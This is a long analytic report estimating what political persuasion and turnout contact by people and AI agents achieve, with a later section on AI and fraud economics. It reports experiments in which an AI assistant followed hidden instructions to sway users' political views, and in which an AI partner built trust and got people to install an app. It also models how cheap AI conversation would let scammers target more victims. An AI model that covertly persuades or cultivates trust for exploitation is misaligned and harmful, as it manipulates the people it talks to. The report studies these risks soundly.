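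Kalla and Broockman accept that small effects could add up in this way. Most of their studies measured one additional contact rather than a whole campaign, and few could have detected an effect as small as a tenth of a point. They suggest that parties could test whole strategies by randomly assigning them to different districts.

However, the same interval runs from a loss of 1,160 votes in the campaign's margin to a gain of 2,200. The opponent can send messages too, and neither side knows in advance which races will be this close. Contact could therefore decide an occasional race, but forecasters have no good reason to predict that it will decide a particular one. Turnout work gains votes more reliably. Texting 100,000 likely supporters in a national election would add about 220 votes, with an interval from 50 to 390, and most of those votes should go to the campaign's candidate.

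### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing is a longer conversation in which the canvasser asks about a voter's views, listens without judging, and exchanges personal stories. It has changed attitudes on issues where short campaign contact usually fails.

In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested a door-to-door conversation of about ten minutes in Miami, where activists feared a backlash against a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Canvassers arrived unannounced and asked voters what they thought of the law. They showed a video with arguments on both sides, then asked about a time when others had judged the voter negatively for being different. They encouraged the voter to connect that experience with those of transgender people, and finished by asking whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind.

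The researchers had invited 68,378 registered voters to an online survey, and 1,825 completed it. Canvassers reached 501 of these people, or 27%. They spoke to about half of them about transgender people and to the rest, as a comparison group, about recycling. The conversations about transgender people raised voters' warmth towards them by about 10 points on a 0–100 scale. The improvement lasted at least three months among both Democrats and Republicans.

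The evidence on the law was weaker. The first two follow-up surveys found no effect on support for it. The researchers suspected that many people in the comparison group did not know the word "transgender", and they found an effect only after adding a definition to the question. Support remained higher among people who had the conversation, even after everyone watched an advertisement attacking such laws.

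In 2015, the journal *Science* retracted an earlier paper by other researchers on this canvassing method, after doubts about whether its data were real (PBS, *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*). Broockman and Kalla collected new data, and their later experiments also found lasting but smaller effects.

*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three of these experiments. In the table, the share reached is the share of people on the canvassers' list who came to the door or phone. The effects are averages among the people reached, including those who then declined to talk.

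| Experiment | Share reached | Effect in standard deviations | Last measured after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, door, Miami | 27% | 0.16 | 3 months |
| Unauthorised immigrants, door | 30% | 0.08 | About 4.5 months |
| Transgender people, door, four other areas | 22% | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, phone | 19% | 0.04 | 1 month |

About 70% of the people reached for the full immigration conversation finished it. On average, the share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. Because only 30% of the list was reached, this 4-point rise works out to about 1.2 points per person on the list. That figure may be too high for an ordinary list, because everyone on this one had already agreed to take a survey.

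### Why long conversations on issues can work

The immigration experiment also tested what made the conversation effective. A shorter version, in which canvassers corrected misconceptions and made the same arguments but did not exchange stories, had no detectable effect. Kalla and Broockman argue that people resist arguments because giving in means admitting they were wrong, and that a story gives them less to argue against. A respectful listener also makes it easier to admit doubt, and voters may persuade themselves.

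The full conversation was also longer, at 11 minutes compared with 5, which might explain part of the difference. But in the second experiment, a version averaging 7.7 minutes had about the same effect as the 10.5-minute version with personal stories. In the shorter version, canvassers showed a video of a transgender woman telling her story but did not tell or ask for personal stories.

Listening may contribute less to persuasion than the original theory suggests, and stories may account for most of the effect. *Listen for a change?*, by Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, used a field experiment to test how much listening adds to persuasion. According to Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, the findings suggest that listening improves the connection between two people but may not make the speaker more persuasive.

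The topic probably matters as much as the technique. Working America's canvassers also held two-way conversations, asking voters which issue mattered most to them before discussing the candidates, but they had no average effect close to the 2016 election. They asked people to choose between a Democrat and a Republican, while the deep canvassers asked about a group of people and the policies affecting them. None of these deep canvassing experiments measured votes, and Kalla and Broockman mention a canvass on abortion in which stories failed to persuade. The evidence therefore doesn't show that deep canvassing would work equally well for a candidate.

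### What to expect from an automated caller or texter

A forecaster should start by assuming that an automated campaign to change votes shortly before a general election will have no effect, and would need strong evidence to predict an effect of more than half a percentage point among the people contacted. Larger effects are more plausible for ballot measures and for issues on which people have no party label to follow. For turnout, the best starting estimate for texts is an increase of about 0.2 points in a national election and 0.6 points in a local one. Results for recorded calls suggest an increase of between zero and 0.6 points.

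A conversational agent could change some of the conditions behind these results. It could lower the cost of surveying voters and of running the early experiments that Working America used to find its audience, though many people would still not answer. It could also hold long conversations without rushing to the next call. Argyle and colleagues (2025) suggest that language models can vary their arguments in real time while keeping a consistent tone, much like a well-trained research assistant. An agent has no life experience to share, but the video experiment suggests that someone else's story can be enough, at least when a person shows it at the door.

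An agent cannot remove party labels or stop the opposing campaign, and it needs people to respond. The political texting firm that spoke to NPR had about one conversation per hundred texts, while canvassers in the immigration experiment reached 30% of their list. Even if an agent's conversations were as persuasive as the canvassers', it would have to text about 30 times as many people to have the same total effect. That could still cost less than sending canvassers, but far more people would receive an unwanted message.

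## Estimating what political contact by AI agents achieves

In recent experiments, AI systems changed people's minds in text conversations more than any group of humans they competed against. Campaigns now use similar systems to text voters, but only one or two recipients in a hundred start a conversation. A forecast of what these texts achieve has to combine the large effect of a conversation with the low response rate, and then allow for differences between the experiments' paid participants and ordinary voters.

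### How persuasive an AI conversation is

Until mid-2025, AI and human persuaders looked about equal. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared the two directly. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. But seven of the twelve comparisons in those studies used a single written message instead of a conversation, and several used models from the GPT-3 generation.

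Two large studies in December 2025, summarised in Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*, suggested that conversations with newer models had bigger effects. In the *Nature* study, conversations changed opposition voters' attitudes and voting intentions in Canada and Poland by around ten percentage points. Its American experiment found an effect about four times that of a typical advertisement, but the figures for advertisements came from earlier experiments with different participants. The other study, in *Science*, tested 19 models on about 77,000 people in the UK.

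Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign videos in one experiment. In August 2025 they randomly assigned Americans to watch a 30- to 60-second campaign video, talk to one of four chatbots, or watch something unrelated. The video raised support for lower college fees for unauthorised immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. An earlier experiment with a similar design, by the same three researchers and others, had found chatbots no more persuasive than campaign advertisements. The newer chatbots also wrote more, with a median of 614 words per conversation compared with 281 for the earlier ones.

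The most demanding test so far compared AI with skilled human persuaders who had strong reasons to win. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 British participants. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 0–100 scale, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. They did not know whether their partner was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

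The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved participants compared with the non-political chat, and how much further AI moved them.

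| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (scale points) | AI's lead (scale points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap, but the improvement in the debaters' own results could be due to chance. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

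These scale points measure agreement, not votes. If everyone's agreement rises from 30 to 40, the average rises by 10 points, but nobody crosses the midpoint. A forecaster who treats a 13-point shift in average agreement as 13 extra votes per hundred conversations assumes something the experiment didn't test.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before they decided, some talked to an AI system and others to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI system raised it by 21.3 pence. Donations of real money are stronger evidence than ratings, although giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller decision than changing a vote.

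### Short messages remove AI's advantage

AI's lead depended on writing long replies quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

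The limit also cut the number of factual claims that AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more. Accuracy mattered less, and participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. More claims may persuade because one of them suits the listener, or because a long list looks like a strong case. The experiment could not separate these explanations. It also limited length and speed together, so it doesn't show how much each limit contributed.

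Instructing a model to supply more information does not always increase its effect. In the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, the instruction made little difference on average, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 to 13 percentage points.

The limited version of AI is the better guide to campaign texting, because phone screens are small and long messages are falling out of use. Tom Carroll, who runs the AI texting company Convos, says the era of the long political text is over. His company's bots open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. An agent that keeps its replies to 50 words may persuade about as well as an excellent human texter, but it would cost far less per conversation and could hold thousands at once.

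Deep canvassing, a slower style of conversation built on listening and personal stories, does not seem to make human persuaders as effective as AI in text. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values or open questions than on facts. AI still led by 6 points compared with those conversations. Persuaders chose their own style, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison, and text may be a poor medium for stories.

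AI can imitate parts of the method. In the earlier experiment on college fees, Chen and colleagues based the chatbot's instructions on training materials from canvassing studies, telling it to listen, build rapport and acknowledge emotions. The chatbot did about as well as a three-minute video of a teacher describing students who could not afford college, both immediately and five weeks later. A campaign that can get people to watch a good video may therefore gain little by having an agent talk to them instead, at least with the 2024 model used in that experiment.

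### How much of the effect lasts

Most of the effect disappears within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 scale points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

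The timing of the contact therefore matters as much as the choice of model. If an agent talks to a voter in January, the effect may have mostly faded by November. A conversation in the last week has less time to fade, but by then the voter has heard more from both sides, and human campaigns have rarely changed votes that late in a general election. None of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments measured votes for candidates.

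### What happens in ordinary use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people who used an AI assistant for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the assistant, 3,160 people entered the experiment.

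For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was supposed to raise the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or personal finances. The other two groups used the assistant without those instructions. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject, as in an ordinary survey experiment.

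Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point after the hidden persuasion and about 21 points after the open conversation. The true shift from hidden persuasion could be zero or close to 4 points.

Part of the difference came from exposure. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of that group never saw a mention. Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it touches on many everyday questions, and they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Someone who isn't paid to use an assistant would probably give it fewer chances to raise the topic.

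Low exposure was not the main obstacle, though. Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who received the argument because of the hidden instructions was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the average for the whole group but less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. One likely reason for the remaining gap is that sentences mentioning basic income totalled a median of 54 words per hidden conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Forgetting may also play a part, because the effect looked larger among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, although that comparison was not randomised.

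The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded. Having more conversations did not make up for how short they were.

Users whose assistant had the hidden instructions also rated it as somewhat more biased and were less willing to recommend it or continue using it (by about 0.11 standard deviations each). Their actual use did not fall detectably during the eight weeks. An operator that argued more often or more forcefully might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to notice.

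The experiment provides little evidence about an agent that opens with an undisguised political message, because this assistant waited for the user to speak. But it shows that weeks of access to returning users do not automatically make a familiar assistant persuasive.

### What it costs to win a vote

Chen and colleagues combined exposure and acceptance in a cost model. They estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a video advertisement. On those figures alone, chatbots appear cheaper.

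The chatbot estimates come from dividing the cost of a conversation by the lasting effect of 5 percentage points. If 100 conversations win five supporters, each supporter costs as much as 20 conversations. An advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered users no payment produced conversations at $3.68 each, including computing costs, or $74 per supporter. With an advertisement that offered users $1, a supporter cost $53. Recruiting people on Prolific, a website where researchers pay for survey participants, cost $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per supporter.

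The video estimate starts from the same 5-point effect, but Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1% of it would survive outside the survey, leaving 0.05 points. The 1% was the lowest guess from their 12 experts, whose median guess was 14%. At $50 per thousand viewings, each viewing costs 5 cents, so each supporter gained costs $100. For the chatbot, they assumed that 100% of the effect would survive, and they acknowledged that this could overstate the chatbot's value.

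The comparison reverses when both methods get the same discount:

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost per supporter, video | Cost per supporter, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate: 1% for video, 100% for chatbot | $100 | $48–$74 |
| 1% for both | $100 | $4,780–$7,360 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $341–$526 |
| 100% for both | $1 | $48–$74 |

Applying the same discount to both may understate the chatbot's effect. Part of the discount reflects inattention, since some people counted as viewing an advertisement look away or mute it, while everyone counted as using the chatbot has at least typed a message. The chatbot would still have to keep between about half and three quarters of its survey effect to match a video that keeps 1%.

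The $7 figure for video is not believable either, because field experiments have rarely found advertising that cheap and effective near an election. Chen and colleagues chose the low discount for this reason, but competing messages and party loyalty weaken a chatbot's arguments too. If a newer chatbot's effect is 1.5 times that of a video, as in the 2026 comparison on immigration, its cost per supporter falls by a third but remains far above the video's under equal discounts.

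The model is more useful for showing what determines the cost than for choosing between methods. Almost all the money went on getting people to talk, and computing cost only about 5 cents per conversation.

### Texting voters in Wisconsin

An agent that texts voters directly can reach them without an advertisement. Defend Our Courts, a group aligned with the Democrats, hired the startup Convos to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, in Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, a client supplies material about the candidate, and the agent sends an opening text and answers any replies.

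Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the group targeted voters it had identified as undecided. One text described its sender as a virtual assistant and invited questions about Taylor's record before election day. The group told the station that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks.

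If the 10,000 includes people who wrote only "stop", the number of real conversations was lower. Two other reported figures, a higher count of 21,316 conversations and a cost of about $84,000, have no primary source to confirm them. The estimates below use them as assumptions. The counts of 10,000 and 21,316 imply that between 0.9% and 1.9% of recipients engaged.

Taylor won by 20 points, according to America Votes, a coalition of progressive groups. In an election with 1.5 million voters, for instance, that margin would be 300,000 votes, about 14 times the higher count of conversations. The coalition's 18 Wisconsin organisations also reported knocking on more than 90,000 doors, making over 220,000 calls and sending 1.1 million pieces of mail, and its partners sent over a million texts. Nobody can separate Convos' contribution from the effects of everything else without a randomly chosen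 group of voters who received no AI texts.

### Claimed response rates and actual conversations

The Wisconsin rate is well below the 5–10% response rate that Marty Santalucia of the AI texting firm Vector Political gave NPR. At that rate, the Wisconsin texts would have drawn 55,000 to 110,000 responses.

Santalucia's firm had only about one conversation per hundred texts. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that 10–20% of people who respond to the firm go on to exchange ten or more texts, which helps explain why the conversation rate is lower than the 5–10% response rate. If each of the firm's 2.5 million texts had gone to a different person, that response rate would mean 125,000 to 250,000 responses, of which 12,500 to 50,000 would become long exchanges. The reported number of conversations falls within that range. The firm may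 therefore be counting only longer exchanges as conversations, though sending several texts to each person would also produce the gap.

For estimating persuasion, the number of longer exchanges is more useful than the response rate. A starting estimate that 1% of recipients have a longer exchange, with a range of 0.5% to 2%, fits both companies' figures. Both companies have a commercial interest in high numbers, and the range may be too high for a campaign without a well-chosen list of recipients.

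### How many votes the texts might have won

The number of votes gained is the product of four quantities:

votes gained = people texted × share who converse × conversation effect × share of the effect that survives

The Wisconsin texts involved 21,316 conversations and cost $84,000. If those conversations had the full lasting 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues found, they would have won 1,066 supporters at $79 each. The experts' median discount leaves only 14% of that effect, which would mean 149 supporters at $563 each.

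| Conversations | Share of the effect that survives | Supporters gained | Cost per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,316 | 100% | 1,066 | $79 |
| 21,316 | 14% | 149 | $563 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 500 | $168 |
| 10,000 | 14% | 70 | $1,200 |

The discount is the least certain number here. The experts gave it for video advertisements, and nobody has measured the equivalent for text conversations. Their guesses ranged from 1% to 60%, which would put the result for 21,316 conversations between 11 and 639 supporters. The 14% figure may be too low, because it partly allows for people who ignore a video, and this calculation has already removed people who ignored the text. It may also be too high, because people who reply can stop after two messages, and many of them may already support the candidate.

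The 5-point effect is also uncertain. It was measured on a policy question five weeks after the conversation, while most Wisconsin conversations took place within three weeks of the vote. Using the immediate effect of 13 points and the 14% discount gives 388 supporters. Using the 20-point immediate effect of newer models instead raises the estimate to about 600. Wisconsin's ballots do not list judges' parties, which may leave more room for persuasion than in a race with party labels.

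Even 600 supporters among 1.1 million recipients would amount to an effect of only 0.05 percentage points per person contacted. That could change the result of a race decided by a few hundred votes, but not one decided by 20 points.

The estimate also leaves out the million people who did not reply. If the text annoyed them, one lost supporter for every 7,200 silent recipients would cancel the gain of 149. But the text may also have reminded some people to vote. Mann and Haenschen estimate that texts from unfamiliar senders have raised turnout by about 0.58 percentage points in low-profile elections. If that applied here, 1.1 million texts would bring about 6,400 extra people to the polls. If those voters split 60–40 for Taylor, her margin would grow by about 1,300 votes, while 149 people switching sides would add at most 298.

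So the plain opening text, which needs no AI, could have had more effect than all the conversations that followed. This assumes that an invitation to ask questions works like an ordinary reminder to vote. It also assumes that recipients had not already received many other reminders, which is doubtful in this race.

### Whether starting the conversation solves the exposure problem

People seldom raise politics with chatbots. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude were about elections or voting, according to figures cited by Velez and colleagues. An agent that contacts people first does not have to wait for them to bring up politics. Such agents might therefore let any campaign with a list of phone numbers achieve the large effects found in survey experiments.

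In the available counts, few of the people reached took part. Chen and colleagues' $1 advertisement drew 0.9% of the people who saw it into a chat. In Wisconsin, 0.9% to 1.9% of the people who received an unsolicited text engaged in some way.

The Wisconsin conversations also cost more than those from Chen and colleagues' three methods, which cost $2.39 to $3.68 each. At a total of $84,000, each Wisconsin conversation cost $3.94 using the higher count and $8.40 using the lower one. If computing cost 5 cents a conversation, 21,316 conversations would account for only about $1,100 of the $84,000. Cheaper or better AI would therefore do little to reduce a campaign's total bill, unless it made people more likely to reply. A cheaper way of sending messages would have a larger effect.

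The agent can, however, reach many more people. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that recruited there would soon run out of people. Convos texted ten times as many in one state within weeks. If a campaign texted 130 million Americans and achieved Wisconsin's response rates, it would have between 1.2 and 2.5 million conversations. If those conversations raised support by 5 percentage points, they would produce 59,000 to 126,000 supporters, or 8,000 to 18,000 when discounted to 14% of that number. That many supporters could change a close national result if their votes fell in the right states, but the campaign would have to send an unwanted message to more than 125 million people.

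Repeated attempts would add fewer conversations than simple multiplication suggests. If 1% of people replied to each text at random, ten texts would draw replies from almost 10% of them. But someone who ignored the first nine is less likely than most to answer the tenth. One Ohio voter told Javaid that she gets up to five political texts a day and is "super, super annoyed" by them. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital marketing, says that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. Apple's phones can now move such texts out of the main inbox, so some recipients may never see them.

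An assistant that prompts its own users has an easier task, and Velez and colleagues came close to testing one. After five weeks, only a third of the group with the hidden instructions had seen a mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story to every user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home screen. Within three weeks, exposure had risen to 60%, which would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace. The prompts clearly increased exposure, but they left 40% of users unreached and did not turn brief mentions into strong arguments.

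The best opportunity for an agent may be a voter who has a question shortly before an election and no easy way to get an answer, because that person is more likely to reply and to read the agent's answer. But the same voter could ask a general-purpose chatbot or search the web, and a campaign can't reliably find such people in advance.

### How a campaign could find out

A campaign could replace much of this guesswork with an experiment. It would send everyone the same opening text, then randomly assign half of those who reply to an agent that argues for the candidate and half to one that only explains how and where to vote. A later survey, seemingly unrelated to the texts, would measure how many more people in the first group support the candidate. Kalla and Broockman used a similar design to study canvassing.

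The main difficulty is sample size. If 10% of the 21,316 people in the higher Wisconsin count answered the survey, each half of the experiment would have about 1,066 respondents. That is enough to reliably detect an effect of about 6 percentage points, but not the 0.7 points that the 14% discount implies. Detecting 0.7 points would take roughly 77,000 respondents in each half, so several campaigns would have to combine their results.

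Effects on turnout are much easier to test, because American voter files record who voted. A campaign with 1.1 million names could text a random half and leave the other half alone. With turnout near 40%, the comparison could detect an increase of about 0.3 percentage points without surveying anyone.

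## Judging the risk of fraud

Like sellers and campaigns, fraudsters who contact strangers get few responses and even fewer payments. Fraudsters do not publish their response rates, so a forecast has to start from the losses that victims report.

### Reported losses in 2025

Americans filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. They reported losing $15.9 billion, up from $12.5 billion in 2024. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts about a million complaints of internet crime, with losses of $20.9 billion. The two totals overlap because the FBI's complaint centre contributes to the FTC's database, so adding them would count some losses twice. The FBI's total also covers crimes aimed at companies, such as the $3 billion lost to fraudsters who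 posed by email as executives or other officials.

The table shows how scammers reached their victims. The shares come from the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). The dollar figures are a year older and come from Business Law Today's *Consumer Sentinel Data as a Business Law Tool*.

| Contact method | Share of reports with a loss, 2025 | Reported losses, 2024 |
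|---|---|---|
| Website or app | 31% | $976 million |
| Social media | 28% | $1,858 million |
| Phone call | 11% | $948 million |
| Email | 10% | $502 million |
| Text | 7% | $470 million |

Losses from fraud that began on social media rose to $2.1 billion in 2025. The ranking of contact methods by dollars lost is uncertain, because the methods recorded for 2024 account for only about half of that year's losses.

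Much of this fraud does not begin with a message to the victim. More than 40% of the people who lost money through social media had ordered something they saw in an advertisement. Calls, emails and texts, which are closer to how an AI agent would contact someone, account for 28% of the reports with a loss. Some social media scams begin with a direct message, but the FTC does not give their share.

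Scam texts are common but usually fail. In 2025, people who reported fraud named texts more often than any other contact method, yet texts accounted for only 7% of the reports with a loss. Calls do more damage when they succeed. Among people aged 60 and over in 2024, the median loss was $2,210 for scams that began with a call and $650 for those that began on social media, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*.

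Older people lose the most. The FBI's figures for 2025 show the pattern, with averages that include complaints without any loss:

| Age | Complaints | Losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
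| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

This does not prove that older people are easier to deceive. Novak (2026) points out in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* that they also have more to lose. The contact method also varies with age. Social media is the contact method in 40% of loss reports from people aged 18 to 29 but only 14% of those from people aged 80 and over, who lose more money through phone calls than through any other method.

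Averages give a poor picture of the typical victim, because a few people lose very large sums. About 123,000 people aged 60 and over told the FTC that they lost money in 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). Their average loss was about $24,000. But the 6% who lost at least $100,000 account for 70% of the total (Inland News Today, 2026, *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025*). The other 94% lost an average of about $8,000.

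In 2025 the FBI also received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These were about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the losses, and calls in which scammers imitated a relative in distress accounted for just over $5 million. These figures are a weak guide to how much fraud involves AI, because many victims never find out that AI was used, as the FBI acknowledges, and others may only suspect it. They also can't show a trend, since the FBI did not record the category in earlier years.

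### What the reports leave out

A 2021 study cited by the FTC found that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a type of non-profit that handles consumer complaints in North America. If the same share of the money lost were reported, actual losses would be about 21 times reported losses.

The 4.8% reporting rate probably doesn't apply to every dollar lost, since someone who loses a house deposit has more reason to report it than someone who loses $40. Older people reported about $2.1 billion in losses of $100,000 or more. If half of all such losses reach the FTC, the true figure is $4.2 billion, but if only 4.8% do, it is about $44 billion. The FTC does not know which is closer, so it estimates that fraud cost older Americans between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025.

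Reports are an even poorer guide to how many people scammers contacted. Someone who immediately deletes a scam text has little reason to report it to the government. If scammers sent ten times as many messages and succeeded a tenth as often, reported losses would stay the same, even though recipients would have far more messages to deal with.

Attempts that people do report are also hard to interpret. On the Better Business Bureaus' own scam-reporting site, the share of reports that included a loss fell from 44.4% in 2024 to 39.8% in 2025 (BBB, 2026). The share could have fallen because recipients became warier, scammers sent more unconvincing messages, or more people reported messages they had ignored, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which.

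### Why some scams open crudely

In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley tried to explain why fraudsters kept using a story that most people recognise as a scam. He argued that bulk email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a correspondence that somebody has to keep up for days or weeks. Many people who answer a believable email will see through the fraud before they pay, which wastes the fraudster's work. An absurd story puts these people off, and the few people who still reply are much more likely to pay.

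This matters more when potential victims are rarer. Suppose one person in 10,000 would eventually pay. If an opening also attracts 1% of the others, the fraudster will have about 100 fruitless conversations for each victim found. A cruder opening may lose some people who would have paid, but it can still be more profitable if it puts off enough of the others.

Herley's argument is mathematical and does not draw on fraudsters' own accounts. Some fraudsters may write crude emails because they cannot write better ones. But the argument implies that if AI lets fraudsters hold conversations for almost no time or money, they no longer need to screen people out.

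### What happens when conversation is nearly free

A fraudster breaks even on conversations when the average takings from them equal their cost:

break-even share of people who pay = cost per conversation ÷ takings per victim

In a hypothetical example, each victim pays $1,000 and a conversation costs $20 in a worker's time. The fraudster breaks even if 2% of the people who reply end up paying. If an AI system holds the same conversation for 20 cents, the break-even share falls to 0.02%, or one person in 5,000.

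Now suppose the fraudster can send the same list either a crude opening or a believable one. Sending costs are small enough to ignore.

| Opening | Replies | People who pay | Share who pay | Profit at $20 a conversation | Profit at $0.20 a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 100 | 5 | 5% | $3,000 | $4,980 |
| Believable | 2,000 | 15 | 0.75% | −$25,000 | $14,600 |

Only the crude opening is worth sending with human workers, but with AI the believable opening earns almost three times as much as the crude one. It also triples the number of victims and leads another 1,985 people to spend time on a conversation that ends without payment.

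Cheaper conversations would also change whom fraudsters target. If 1% of conversations with people on low incomes end in payment, a fraudster who spends $20 on each conversation needs to take more than $2,000 from each victim to profit. At 20 cents per conversation, anything above $20 is enough. People with small savings would become worth pursuing, as would people who reply slowly or take a long time to convince. The number of victims should then grow faster than the total amount lost, and the median loss should fall.

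American reports have not yet shown this pattern. The number of older people reporting losses of $100,000 or more rose from 1,136 in 2020 to 6,769 in 2025, and these losses drove most of the increase in total reported losses. Victims of small frauds may not report them, but the figures are consistent with fraudsters still concentrating their effort on people with a lot of money.

### Inside romance scams

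The best evidence on how fraudsters use AI concerns romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks and then steers them towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from inside these operations in Southeast Asia, along with five victims. Most of the insiders were survivors of human trafficking whom criminal gangs had forced to do the work.

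In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on making contact and building trust, the jobs that AI could most easily take over. The insiders' accounts also support Herley's reasoning about labour, although these scams open with ordinary friendly messages rather than crude ones. Workers screened people over the first few conversations and dropped those who had little money, replied rarely or remained doubtful.

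From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all said workers used it every day. Workers mainly used it to polish writing, translate and draft replies. The researchers received no reports of an AI system handling the whole trust-building stage alone. Insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for AI models. This is a serious objection to the 20-cent conversation in the example, because a romance scam can involve weeks of daily messages. The objection weakens as AI prices fall.

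Researchers recruited the insiders through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the sample may not represent the industry. Gangs that had already replaced most of their workers with AI would also have fewer former workers to interview.

### A seven-day test of trust

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could win people's trust over a week. They asked volunteers to text each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. One partner was a person and the other was an AI system, but the volunteers did not know this. The two partners followed similar plans for building a platonic friendship. Of the 32 people who started the main study, 22 finished.

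At the end, participants reported more overall trust in the AI partner than in the other partner, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if people trusted both equally (p = 0.007). They also reported more emotional trust in the AI partner and felt more connected to it. Its higher scores on reliability and on a scale of online trust could be due to chance.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 participants, 10 (46%) did so for the AI partner and 4 (18%) for the human partner. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people complied with both. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and about 18% of the time if none of them did.

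The human partner also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some participants may have preferred one of the apps. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, while real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. A comparison with real scammers could therefore show a smaller gap or none.

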